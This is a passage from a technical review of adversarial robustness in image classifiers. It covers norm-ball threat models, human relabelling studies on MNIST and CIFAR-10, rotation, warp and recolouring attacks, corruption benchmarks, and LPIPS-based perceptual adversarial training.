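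- With ε at or above ε\*(*x*), the ball includes *x*₂. A model that is robust throughout the ball gives *x*₂ the label of *x*, which is wrong.

For the tennis ball, a budget large enough to cover the noise also covers the strawberry. Choosing a separate budget for each picture would not help, since the argument concerns only one picture. A robust model has to get *x*₂ wrong if the budget is large, but the model might still handle *x*₁ correctly if the budget is small. This is a reason to prefer small budgets, although they leave many harmless changes unprotected.

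### What an aligned distance would require

The obvious remedy is a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned one is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people. For handwritten digits, the main part of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Collect ten labelled pictures, one for each digit.
2. Take any new picture that people would read as a digit, say a 3. The collection contains one 3 and nine other digits.
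3. Because the distance is aligned, the new picture is closer to the 3 than to any of the other nine.
4. So we can find the nearest of the ten pictures and copy its label, and the answer will always be right.

Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, defined as 0 between two pictures that get the same label and 1 between two that do not. Finding an aligned distance first is therefore not a shortcut to a good classifier, because it would already solve the whole task.

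The lemma is about distances that keep labels together, and does not rule out distances that track how noticeable a change is. Under an aligned distance, a 3 in anyone's handwriting has to be closer to the original 3 than a version with a few pixels moved to make a 5. A distance based on noticeability would normally place the 5 closer, so it would be misaligned. It could still be useful, because if people cannot see any difference below some threshold, they will not change the label below it either, and a ball of that size would be safe. However, a model robust only within that ball could still fail on changes that are visible but harmless, like the recoloured dog.

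### Redrawing digits within the budget

To test whether the balls used in practice contain wrongly labelled pictures, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that turns one MNIST digit into another with as small a change as it can find. The program rotates, shifts, slants and resizes training digits from other classes, and looks for a close match to the original. For the 0-norm, it then copies over only the parts of the difference that seem necessary for the new digit. For the infinity-norm, it blends the original towards the new digit as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

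Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Of the 100 unaltered digits used in the study, 98 got the same label from everyone who saw them.

| Change allowed | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, about 26 pixels on average | Program | 55% |
| Infinity-norm, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Infinity-norm, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Infinity-norm, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
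| Infinity-norm, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Some of these rates may be slightly too high. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, an earlier version of the study, has the same 55% and 21% in its table, but its text reports only 48 and 14 digits out of 100 for which at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a new label. But neither the program nor the researcher could try every change in the ball, so the true share of digits whose label can change within it is probably higher. Either way, the conventional ball of 0.3 contains a different digit for a fair number of test digits.

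At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new human label for 33% of the relabelled digits, and an adversarially trained network gave it for none. I would not rely on this comparison, because it uses only about 21 images and the ordinary network in the 2019 version got none right either. A series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4 is better evidence.

Networks trained with larger perturbation budgets agreed with people less often about the relabelled digits. Even a network trained with a budget of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

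Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network by Zhang and colleagues. For at least 87% of the MNIST test digits, a proof guarantees that this network still gives the correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

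The proof is correct, and these results follow from it. People had relabelled 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that never changes its answer will match people only on the remaining 63% and 12%.

### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore such large changes and still score well on ordinary test digits, partly because the in-between shapes that would expose the mistake hardly ever occur in MNIST. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The rounding barely affects its accuracy on real MNIST digits, but a picture that people read as a 4 because of some grey strokes can become identical to a 1 once those strokes are rounded away.

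Tramèr and colleagues use the term *overly robust features* for properties that predict the label well in the dataset and are hard to alter, but that people don't use to decide the label. One example they suggest is the number of bright pixels, since a high count in MNIST is a fairly good sign of an 8.

Their mathematical model shows how this can happen. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers. The first, *x*₁, is either +0.5 or −0.5, and people decide the label by its sign. The second, *x*₂, is either +1 or −1. Its sign matches the label barely more than half of the time in the world at large, but 99% of the time in the dataset, because whoever assembled the dataset removed unusual inputs.

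A classifier that looks only at *x*₂ will be right on about 99% of the dataset. It will also be robust to changes of up to 0.99 per number, because they are too small to flip the sign of *x*₂. But changing *x*₁ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the label people would give. An attacker can therefore stay within the 0.99 limit and make the classifier disagree with people on practically every input it had right, and no test on the dataset's own labels would reveal this.

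If the designers know that *x*₂ should not matter, they can randomise it during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by adding rotations and shifts of the digits to adversarial training. These networks agreed with people more often about the relabelled digits, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

### Photographs at the usual budget

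MNIST budgets are large, and so were the budgets Sharif and colleagues used to mislead people with photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10 photographs and the standard budget of 8/255. They trained a model that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and then examined the 2,629 altered pictures it got wrong.

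Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each of these pictures and rated their confidence as low or high. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human raters gave the same wrong label as the model, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. Most of the others showed nothing clear.

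Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The researchers also estimated that people would correctly label 90.46% of all 10,000 altered pictures. This estimate depends on the untested assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the model got right.

The same paper predicts how robust accuracy would grow with larger models and more and better training data. The predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues take the similarity of the two figures as a sign that invalid pictures explain the ceiling. The similarity is suggestive, but one figure is a long extrapolation and the other depends on three colleagues who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study. The raters'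 accuracy was also only about 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, so they misread more than a tenth of the originals too, and some of the pictures were hard even before they were altered.

The 727 is therefore a rough count, but it is direct evidence that the usual budget for photographs sometimes allows an attack to change the correct label, at least when the attack targets a very robust model. A leaderboard score of 75% partly reflects pictures whose expected answer is no longer a good one.

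### How far apart the classes are

There is a reply to all this, which is that the usual budgets are much smaller than the gaps between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the infinity-norm distance between every training picture and the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset:

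| Dataset | Budget they considered typical | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. Half the distance matters because the paper proves that if pictures of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than *r*. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A change smaller than *r* leaves a picture less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so its label stays the same.

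Yang and colleagues conclude that robust models lose accuracy on unaltered pictures because of how they are trained, and that the loss is avoidable in principle. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) likewise presents the result as an argument against an inevitable trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

But these distances are measured between pictures in the dataset, and people can also read pictures that lie between them. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 is well under the limit of 0.368, so the theorem guarantees that some classifier keeps the original label for every picture within that budget. People relabelled 21% of the digits that the program had changed by that much, and this classifier would be wrong on every digit they relabelled. On CIFAR-10, the limit of 0.106 is just above the distance at which Sharif and colleagues got people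 to mislabel most of their misleading photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid pictures needed changes less than a third as large as that limit.

So the reply rebuts the claim that accuracy and robust accuracy must conflict when both are scored by the dataset's labels, but it doesn't show that those labels stay correct throughout the ball.

### Which label counts as correct

Much of the disagreement comes down to how one defines an error on a changed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the model's answer with. Two of them matter most here. For a changed picture *x*′ within distance ε of *x*:

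- **Against the original label:** the model is wrong if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*).
- **Against the true label of the changed input:** the model is wrong if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*′).

In both cases, the robust error is the share of test pictures with at least one such *x*′. The two errors are equal whenever the human label is the same across the ball. Adversarial training, certificates and leaderboards all use the original label.

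A classifier that always agreed with people would have no robust error when scored by the true label, however large the allowed perturbation, but it could do badly when scored by the original label. On MNIST at 0.3, it would fail on at least the 21% of digits that the program turned into something else, so its robust accuracy could not exceed 79%. The adversarially trained network that Tramèr and colleagues tested scored 92% by the original label, so the standard benchmark would rank it above the classifier that makes no mistakes.

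The same thing can happen without pictures. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that accept a string of bits only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires two particular bits and a model has learned a rule that requires those two and 18 more. Take a random string that the true rule rejects. An attacker has to flip about ten bits on average to make the model accept it, so the model looks very robust when judged by the original label. To make the model wrong, the attacker only has to set the two bits that matter to 1, which takes one or two flips. The true rule then accepts the string, but the model almost certainly still rejects it.

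Diochnos and colleagues recommend defining errors by the true label of the changed input, and using the original label as an approximation when the true one is unavailable, as it usually is. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the original label for that reason. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the same label before and after it. This avoids penalising a model for changing its answer when the right answer has changed, but it also ignores models that wrongly keep their answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still assumes that changes preserve the label, an assumption it calls "subtle".

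### Robust models outside the ball

A model can also keep its answer when a change is far too large for any norm ball. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) set a minimum size for the change, where other attacks set a maximum, and searched for pictures that the model still labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10 the changes reached a 2-norm of 16, which is 32 times the usual limit, and the pictures became coloured noise. The model remained 100% accurate and almost fully confident.

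In a pilot with five people and 260 judgements, human accuracy fell from 85% on untouched pictures to 8% on the most heavily changed ones, where participants chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The last two figures come from only 12 judgements. Random noise of the same size made pictures about as hard for people to recognise, so the notable result is the model's confidence. Most of the changed pictures would not be invariance adversarial examples as Tramèr and colleagues define them, because people saw no new digit or object. Under the broad definition, the model's labels are still errors, because the human oracle would return "no valid label". An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy kept its labels just as reliably.

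In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust models on pictures that people can still classify. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet models confidently placed in different categories, such as a lion and a golden retriever. Sixty participants then chose between the two categories for 1,008 pictures in total. The four models used in the search agreed with individual participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

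The two models in each pair always gave opposite answers, so their average agreement with people had to be 50%. One model could still have come out clearly ahead, but none of the four did. Seventeen other robust models, which had no part in making the pictures, give a fairer measure of the general gap. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's robust accuracy and how often it agreed with people.

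## Rotations, colours and weather as allowed changes

A norm ball leaves out many changes that people hardly care about, such as the slight rotations that Sharif and colleagues measured. The standard can instead list such changes by name and require the right answer under each. Each item on the list is a transformation *T* with adjustable parameters *c* and a set *C* of allowed values for them. A model *f* withstands the transformation on a picture *x* if *f*(*T*(*x*, *c*)) is the label people gave *x* for every *c* in *C*. The set *C*, which somebody has to choose, serves as the budget.

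### Turning and shifting

Rotation and translation need only three parameters: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They chose these limits to keep the pictures visually similar, but did not test them on people. A 30-degree tilt is easy to see, so this standard can assume at most that the label stays the same. Even that depends on the rotation limit, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

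Rotating and shifting a picture involves so few parameters that an attacker can try a grid of 775 combinations. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 2.8% when the attacker could pick the worst combination on the grid. Accuracy was 60.9% with one random combination per picture and 20.1% with the worst of ten, so the attacker doesn't need to know the network's internals. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack within norm balls, was much weaker than the grid search and left accuracy at 62.7%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and gradient descent gets stuck on them.

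Rotation also pushes the corners of an image out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and accuracy still fell to 6.6%.

Adversarial training on an infinity-norm ball hardly helped against the grid attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way got 6.0% right, and an MNIST network got 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary one. Training on the transformations themselves worked far better. For each training picture, the researchers drew ten random transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss. At test time, they took a majority vote of the network's predictions on several randomly transformed copies. Together these steps raised accuracy under attack to 82% on CIFAR-10, though only to 56% on ImageNet.

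### Warps and recolouring

A smooth warp has many more parameters. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) gave every pixel of the new picture a small arrow pointing to the place in the original from which it takes its colour. If the arrow ends between pixels, the new pixel gets a weighted average of the four nearest. Free arrows could scramble the picture completely, so the attack minimises

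(how far the network is from giving the chosen wrong label) + τ × (how much neighbouring arrows differ)

The attack sets no upper limit on how far a pixel may move. It only applies this penalty, whose weight τ the researchers set to 0.05. Sliding the whole picture sideways incurs no penalty, because all the arrows stay equal. The attack succeeded 99.56% of the time against a CIFAR-10 network that was 93.2% accurate on unaltered pictures. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that participants in a study by Xiao and colleagues found the warped pictures more similar to the originals than pictures from two pixel-based attacks.

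Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, left the pixels in place and changed their colours, using one function *g* for the whole picture:

(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) → (*g*(*x*₁), …, *g*(*x*ₙ))

If Laidlaw and Feizi's attack lightens one red pixel, it must lighten every pixel of exactly that red by the same amount. This mostly preserves edges and shading, so the attack can make larger changes before the picture looks wrong. The attack chooses new colours for a grid of reference colours and interpolates the colours in between. Laidlaw and Feizi let each of the red, green and blue values move by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit per pixel, and penalised moving similar colours in different directions.

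They appear to have chosen these limits by looking at the results. For example, they used a coarser grid along the brightness scale because a finer one sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 5.9%, and to 3.0% when they used a colour scale on which equal distances look like roughly equal changes to people.

Other researchers have drawn the limits of harmless recolouring differently, so even "changes of colour that people disregard" has several definitions. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes a simple colour-adjustment filter, an attack that uses a pretrained colourisation network, and another that changes colours selectively according to what each part of the picture shows.

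### Fog, blur and frost

These changes can all happen without an attacker, since cameras tilt and light changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) studied robustness without an attacker in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their test set, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 corruptions, including snow, frost, fog, motion blur and JPEG compression. The researchers chose the corruptions and five severities for each. A model's score is its average performance over this fixed set, not its worst-case performance.

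Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors on each by those of AlexNet, an older network. On unaltered photographs, the newer ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%). On corrupted photographs it made 77% as many, averaged over the 15 corruption types, so its relative advantage was about half as large.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) objects that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, translations or hidden parts. Hendrycks and Dietterich did include small rotations and shifts in a companion set, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model changes its answer as a picture changes gradually.

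### Why the list does not close

A short list would be enough if training against one kind of change also protected a model against the others. Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks against different attacks and then tested each network on all of them. The table gives the percentage of pictures labelled correctly:

| Trained against | Unaltered | Recolouring | Pixel changes up to 8/255 | Smooth warps | All three combined |
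|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Pixel changes | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Smooth warps | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| All three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Training a network against pixel changes protected it from recolouring better than training against recolouring, which did not protect it from pixel changes. Training against both combined failed to protect the network from the combination, and left it weaker against each type of change than a network trained against that type alone.

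Part of the difficulty may be unavoidable. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) analyse a simple task where the label is +1 or −1. To put figures on it, suppose each input has one strong number, which equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak numbers, which scatter widely around an average of 0.03 times the label. There are two natural ways to classify such inputs:

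- **Use the strong number.** Changing every number by 0.06 cannot flip its sign, but changing this one number by 2 can.
- **Add up the weak numbers.** Their sum is usually around +300 or −300, so changing one of them by 2 makes almost no difference. Changing all of them by 0.06 moves the sum by 600 and reverses the answer.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is what a classifier gets by always answering +1. They also prove that nearly the same limit holds for small changes to every number combined with rotations, because a rotation can move the strong number and hide it among the weak ones. Photographs are much more complicated than this data, so the proof shows that robustness to one attack can conflict with robustness to another, but not that it does for them.

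In their experiments the conflict was milder, usually adding 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each attack separately. A CIFAR-10 network trained only against pixel changes of up to 4/255 withstood 71.0% of those attacks, but got only 8.7% right when the attacker could choose between pixel changes and the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues. Training on whichever attack was worse for each picture raised the second figure to 65.7%.

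Better training can reduce the accuracy lost when a model must resist several kinds of change. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a network against three norm balls at once. At every step of the attack, their method tries one move for each norm and keeps the move that raises the loss most. The resulting CIFAR-10 network was 47.0% accurate when the attacker could use any of the three balls, compared with 40.6% for the best simpler method. Compared with networks trained on a single norm, it lost 2.7 points against infinity-norm attacks and gained 2.7 against 2-norm attacks. It lost more on unaltered pictures, scoring 81.1% compared with the 2-norm network's 90.2%. So training against a longer list of changes does not always lower accuracy on every item, but it still lowers accuracy somewhere.

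An attacker can also combine allowed changes. Suppose the list allows darkening the whole picture by up to 10%, or changing each pixel by up to 0.03. Doing both can turn two pixels of brightness 0.80 into 0.75 and 0.72. Pixel changes alone could not move them that far, and uniform darkening would have kept them equal. Laidlaw and Feizi prove in general that, for grey pictures that are not too dark, combining the two kinds of change gives results that neither can produce alone. When Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split a budget between rotation and pixel changes, keeping each within its own limit, their model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

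### Attacks kept out of training

If no list is complete, a test that uses only the attacks a model trained on will overstate its robustness. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks, four of them new, for testing models on changes missing from their training. The defences of the time provided little robustness to these attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly discourage training on their 15 corruptions, because people can cope with a new photo filter without practising on it and the benchmark should measure whether a model can too.

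Such a test is still a list, and once it is public, developers can foresee what is on it. Perceptual adversarial training instead uses a single distance computed by a neural network.

### Measuring how much people tolerate

In all these families, researchers set the limits by their own judgement. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured them instead, in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They were writing requirements for safety-critical vision software, such as that in self-driving cars, and wanted a program to be able to check them. Their rule is that if a change does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's.

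They used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to decide which changes matter for safety. Of 50 transformations in two existing collections, 45 matched a hazard on the checklist, and they kept eight, including frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness and contrast. For frost, the procedure goes like this:

1. **Score the change.** The same frost setting can ruin one photograph and barely touch another, so the limit applies to the result and not to the setting. The score is 1 minus a computed estimate of how much visual information survives. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.
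2. **Test people.** Participants saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and said whether it showed a car. There were 1,000 pairs of original and frosted photographs. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
3. **Find the limits.** The researchers sorted the pairs by score and looked for the point where people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For frost it was 0.84. People kept giving the same answers as on the originals up to 0.91.
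4. **Write the requirements.** Over frosted pictures scoring up to 0.84, the model must be at least as accurate as it is on the originals. Over those scoring up to 0.91, it must keep its answers at least as often as it does under the very slightest frost. The second requirement needs no correct labels.
5. **Check the model.** A program draws 200 batches of 50 photographs, adds random frost within the limits, and tests whether the model meets each requirement with 95% confidence.

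About 2,000 people took part across the eight transformations. Their accuracy held until the score reached 0.98 for blur, but only until 0.48 for random colour changes. On the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost dropped to 0.61, so each limit applies only to one task and one kind of picture. The measurements can also be used to check other lists of allowed changes. For example, the frost in ImageNet-C stays within what people tolerate, but its brightness changes go beyond it.

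None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the pass mark was close to impossible for the best models. ResNet-50 was 99.53% accurate at spotting cars in the original pictures and 99.08% accurate with added noise. Given the reported uncertainty, it had to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy pictures than on the originals to pass, which would have required an accuracy above 100%. The same procedure counted uncertainty in people's favour, because it set their limit at the point where a drop in performance became statistically significant.

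The size of the drops is more informative. The ImageNet models mostly lost between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy within the human limits, and the CIFAR-10 models between 0.8 and 8. One CIFAR-10 model fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people had coped with.

The requirements compare a model's performance on changed images only with its own performance on the originals, so a model that always gives the same answer would pass unless a minimum accuracy on the originals is also required. The score suits noise, blur and changes of light or colour, but not rotations or warps, because these move parts of the image. Both requirements average over random changes, so a model could meet them and still fail against someone who tries several frost patterns and keeps the worst. In the rotation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, the worst of ten random tries did far more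 damage than a single try.

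## Perceptual distances computed by neural networks

Norms are poor measures of what people notice, and no list of transformations is complete. A third approach still allows any image within a fixed distance of the original, but replaces the norm with a *perceptual distance*, a computed number meant to track how different two pictures seem to people. If the distance were accurate, a single limit would cover faint noise, small warps, slight recolourings, and subtle changes that nobody had thought to list.

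Engineers wanted such a number long before adversarial examples, mainly to judge compressed pictures. *Structural similarity*, or SSIM, dates from 2004 and is still common. It slides a small window over both pictures and compares their average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark at each position. Identical pictures score 1. Brightening a photograph slightly hardly affects its contrast or pattern, so the score stays close to 1, while blurring lowers it. Papers on attacks often report SSIM to show that the changes to a picture are small, and *AFLOW* (2023) reports 0.9952. But SSIM compares the same position in both pictures, so it works poorly when the contents have moved or bent.

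### How LPIPS compares two pictures

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, took their distance from the inside of an image classifier. Each layer of a network such as AlexNet turns a picture into a grid, with a list of numbers at every position. These numbers, the *activations*, measure how strongly various patterns, such as edges or textures, appear in that part of the picture. The distance, called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), works like this:

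1. Pass both pictures through the same trained network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its length, so that only the mix of patterns counts and not their overall strength.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, and multiply each difference by a weight for that pattern.
4. Square the results and add them up, then average over the positions in each layer and sum over the layers.

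In symbols, with *ŷ* for the normalised activations of *x*, *ŷ*₀ for those of the other picture *x*₀, and *w* for the weights:

*d*(*x*, *x*₀) = sum over layers of [ average over positions of ‖*w* ⊙ (*ŷ* − *ŷ*₀)‖² ]

The sign ⊙ means multiplying item by item. Suppose a layer has only two patterns, and their activations at some position are 3 and 4. Normalised, they become 0.6 and 0.8. If a change to the picture doubles the activations to 6 and 8, the normalised values stay the same and the position adds nothing to the distance. If the change swaps them to 4 and 3, each normalised value changes by 0.2, which adds 0.08 when all weights are 1.

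### The choices behind the distances

To test how well these distances match human judgement, Zhang and colleagues made two distorted copies of each of many 64 by 64 pixel patches from photographs. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, warps and the output of networks that sharpen or colour pictures. People chose the copy that looked closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average, and the researchers collected 484,000 of these choices.

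A measure's score on each patch is the share of people who chose the same copy. If four out of five people chose the first copy, a measure that also picks it scores 80%. Since people often disagree, a person would average only 73.9%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| 2-norm | 63.2% |
| Activations of VGG, a larger classifier | 67.0% |
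| Activations of AlexNet | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

AlexNet's activations close about half of the gap between the 2-norm and a person in matching human judgements of similarity, although AlexNet was never trained on such judgements. On the output of real image-processing programs, fitting the weights to the human choices added at most 1.5 percentage points, and retraining the whole network on those choices made the results worse. Networks trained without any human labels did about as well as the classifiers, but networks with random weights did much worse. Zhang and colleagues concluded that perceptual similarity emerges in any network that learns to predict important structure in the world.

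*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether a perceptual distance needs deep networks and notes that better classifiers can produce worse distances.

The patches were too small to show much besides texture and colour. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted a distance that also covered pose, layout and the number of objects. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from a single prompt, and asked people which of two pictures was more similar to the third. After each of ten rounds of voting, they dropped every set on which people had disagreed. The final dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 sets with about seven unanimous votes each.

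DreamSim joins the outputs of three large vision networks into one list of numbers for each picture. The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Before any tuning, this distance agreed with people on 90.8% of the test sets. Fu and colleagues then adjusted under 1% of the networks' parameters to fit the human choices, which raised agreement to 96.2%.

That figure is not comparable with the 69% for LPIPS, because Fu and colleagues had removed four-fifths of their sets, including all those on which people disagreed. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) shows how much excluding such cases can raise agreement. A version of LPIPS agreed with people 69.8% of the time on all of Zhang and colleagues' test patches, and 92.4% of the time on those where people's choice was unanimous.

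Both collections use comparisons because, as *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) explains, people find it hard to give consistent similarity scores to single pairs. Even comparisons depend on what people attend to. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* avoids the problem by naming an aspect, such as lighting or pose, in each question.

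Comparisons also don't show where to set the perturbation budget that a threat model needs. We can know that one picture is closer to the original than another without knowing whether either could pass for it.

### Training on everything that looks the same

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define an ideal distance *d*\* as how different two pictures appear to people. Two pictures are indistinguishable if *d*\* is at most a threshold ε\*, which may vary from picture to picture. Their ideal threat model allows every altered version *x*′ of a picture *x* for which *d*\*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε\*. Since nobody can compute *d*\*, they replace it with *d*, a version of LPIPS that uses equal weights and takes the square root of the total. The resulting *neural perceptual threat model* allows every *x*′ for which *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε.

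Searching this ball is harder than searching a norm ball, because no simple clipping step brings a picture back inside. The main attack, the *Lagrangian perceptual attack*, therefore turns the limit into a penalty. It looks for the *x*′ that maximises

(how far the model is towards a wrong answer) − λ × max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to the picture's distance outside it. The attack tries different values of λ, then moves the result back into the ball if it lies outside.

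*Perceptual adversarial training* is Madry and colleagues' adversarial training with this ball in place of a norm ball. Its attack saves time by skipping the search over λ and the final step, so some training pictures lie slightly outside the budget. The distance can come from a separate network or from the classifier being trained. If it comes from the classifier, the definition of "similar" changes as the classifier learns.

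Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches what people notice by showing them an original and an altered photograph for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asking if the two were the same. They tested seven kinds of change at three strengths each: pixel changes limited by the infinity-norm and by the 2-norm, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression works with, the smooth warps of Xiao and colleagues, the recolouring of Laidlaw and Feizi, and two attacks limited by LPIPS itself. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. People called identical photographs different only 4.1% of the time.

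The share of "different" answers for each attack rose with the average LPIPS distance of its pictures. With AlexNet as the underlying network, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The two attacks limited by LPIPS are useful here because they searched the ball for the most damaging pictures. If the ball had been full of obviously altered pictures, the answers would probably have shown it.

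Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The column for all five attacks counts a picture as correct only if the classifier withstands every one of the five kinds of change not limited by LPIPS:

| Trained against | Unaltered | All five attacks | Lagrangian perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
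| Infinity-norm changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 2-norm changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual changes | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The perceptually trained classifier withstood all five attacks together more than twice as often as the next best classifier, though its training used none of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that equally noticeable changes of different kinds have similar LPIPS distances but very different norms. A norm ball large enough to contain the warps would also contain far stronger noise, and training on the whole ball would ruin the classifier.

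On CIFAR-10, the advantage of perceptual training over training directly on several attacks is less clear. A classifier trained on the worst of four attacks for each picture withstood all four on 21.4% of pictures and was 84.0% accurate on unaltered ones. The perceptually trained classifier closest to it in accuracy, at 82.4%, withstood all four on 21.9%. Another perceptually trained classifier reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 71.6%. Perceptual training took a quarter of the time and didn't require a list of attacks to train on.

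The biggest problem appears in the last column of the ImageNet-100 table, where the attacker can use the whole ball and the best classifier fails on nearly every picture. The 32.5% therefore reflects partial protection against five particular attacks, not robustness to every change that looks small. Even perfect robustness within the ball would not cover visible but harmless changes such as a 30-degree tilt. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance covering all such changes would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

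### Fooling the distance

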